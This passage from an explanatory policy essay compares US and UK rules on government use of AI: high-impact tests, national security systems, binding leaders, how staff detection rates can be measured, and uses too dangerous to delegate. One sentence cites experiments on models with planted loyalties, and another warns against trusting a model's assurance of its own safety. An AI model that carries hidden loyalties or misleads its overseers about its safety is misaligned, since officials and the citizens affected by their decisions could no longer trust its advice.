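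| Trump's memorandum | Several vendors, testing, government control of deployed systems, accountable commanders | US national security agencies | It directs officials, not the president |
| UK draft staff guidance | Check output, explain decisions, disclose use, protect sensitive information | Addressed to government staff | No mention of ministers |

Vought's rules are the most demanding. AI counts as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, access to services or safety. The rules still apply when a person approves the result. The agency must assess the expected benefits and harms, have someone who did not develop the system review the assessment, and get a signature from whoever accepts the risk. It must stop any use that does not comply.

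This partly answers Ben Green's complaint that agencies use a human overseer to excuse a doubtful system. But much depends on what counts as a "principal basis". Vought presumes that AI used as a principal basis for screening job applicants is high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office said in August 2026 that uses which support the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the high-impact category. That is reasonable if recruiters weigh the model's recommendation against other evidence. But if they usually follow it, the model is the main basis for the decision, even if the agency records it as support.

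The same test would exclude much of the advice leaders receive. A president who consults a model and three advisers about tariffs can say the model was not a principal basis for the decision. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive requirements that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, though the agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver.

The rules also exclude national security systems, which account for another large group of uses. The legal definition of these systems covers intelligence work, the command of military forces and equipment integral to a weapon, among other uses (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). The Pentagon's targeting software therefore comes under Trump's memorandum instead. Trump requires AI in these systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and gave officials 90 days to write a governance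 policy with the details.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials assess the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what the system may lawfully do. He wants Congress to set those limits. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, thinks the memorandum continues President Biden's policy more than it changes it. But he argues that making commanders accountable works only if the people enforcing the rules respect institutional checks, and that many doubt this White House does.

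British rules leave more to each official's judgment. The draft staff guidance told officials to be ready to explain any decision made using AI and not to use it "if you're unsure". Taken literally, the second instruction would stop anyone who distrusts a model from using it. Judging by the duties Koopman reports, the version rewritten for the AI minister kept most of the draft's rules on responsible use.

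Other British rules vary with the job. The Government Communications' *Generative AI policy* lets communications staff use AI to write first drafts. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards* collects approved guidance from across government and tells staff to always check their own department's guidance too. AlgorithmWatch finds that British, German and EU documents tell officials to oversee AI but fail to say how to detect a bias that survives fact-checking. One of the rules it is working on would require officials to show how they challenged or accepted the choices in a model's answer.

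### Could a rule bind the leader?

Rules for staff don't cover the leader, whose mistakes may do the most harm. When a prime minister privately asks a chatbot a question, *d* may be close to zero because nobody else sees the answer.

A government can write rules on AI use for the people who make decisions. In April 2025, Britain's judiciary issued updated AI guidance to judges as well as their clerks and support staff, according to New Law Journal's *Chatbot & AI guidance refresh for judges* (2025). A head of government is harder to bind because he or she can often change the rules for the executive. The rules may also not cover party business, such as Andy Burnham's Cardiff speech to Welsh Labour.

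When asked about sensitive executive decisions, Bryson replied that the rules for using generative AI well and the separate rules for making such decisions well both apply. On this view, a leader who consults a model still needs whatever legal advice and consultation the decision would otherwise have required. The leader's office could send any chatbot answer the leader wants to act on, along with its prompt, to the official who would normally advise on the subject. This would add a check by someone who knows the field, though it depends on the leader's cooperation.

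### Which methods have evidence behind them?

A few of these methods have experimental support. In one trial, warning lights and accuracy figures improved the scores of doctors using ChatGPT, which suggests that a better display can raise *d* even among experts. Tests on easy questions suggest that varying a question works better than repeating it. Experiments with planted loyalties suggest that inspecting the training data works better than questioning the finished model. AlgorithmWatch's tests are small, and they show that wording can change an answer but not that any particular procedure prevents this.

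The Pentagon replaced Claude with other models, so removing it tested whether a government can do without one vendor, not whether it can work without AI.

Much of the rest consists of recommendations. Fourie and colleagues, Nadella, Vought and the Government Digital Service's draft do not report trials in which offices that followed their advice made fewer mistakes than others. Without such trials, the case for limiting access is the strongest, because companies have refined these limits over decades of dealing with human insiders. The case for reaching one's own view first is weaker, because the benefit depends on busy people doing it conscientiously.

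A leader's office could measure its own *d* by planting known errors in practice briefings. If staff caught 16 of 20, their true detection rate would probably be between about 58% and 92%, which is above the break-even point in the earlier example. The planted errors would have to include omissions, and the staff would have to be as rushed as usual.

### Uses to refuse

Some uses are too dangerous even with good checks. Suppose a model is wrong only 1% of the time, staff catch 80% of its errors, and *G* and *c* are the same as before. Using the model is then worthwhile only if the harm from an uncaught error is less than about 400 times the benefit of good advice. A mistaken nuclear strike would do far more harm than that. Nobody can measure *p* for a decision that governments hardly ever make, either. A government should therefore not let a model choose whether to use nuclear weapons, or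 let a person with three minutes to decide simply approve the model's choice.

Leaders should also not dismiss or investigate an aide solely because a model suggests that the aide is disloyal. The suggestion may have no source to check, and the aide might be the person most likely to notice that the model is wrong. For similar reasons, nobody should accept a model's assurance that it is safe to use.

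A government should let a model it does not trust decide a person's case only if that person can appeal quickly and have an error undone. Vought requires agencies to offer people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. If a model's error stops someone's disability payments, a quick appeal limits the loss.

Using an AI system can expose secrets before there is an answer to check. Once an official sends a negotiating position to a public chatbot, the company that runs it has that information, and checking the reply carefully does not change that.

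The official rules prohibit few uses outright. Trump's memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI to conduct unlawful surveillance, censor free speech or embed ideological bias, and leaves autonomous weapons to a separate directive. Vought tells agencies to stop using AI when they can't adequately reduce the risk, but leaves that judgment to them.

A government can consult a model without letting it make the decision. It would be reckless for a president to let a model choose between two responses to an attack, but advisers could still ask it, on a secure system, what is missing from both plans. If it raised a bad objection, they would lose only a few minutes, provided they had the time and knowledge to recognise the objection as bad.
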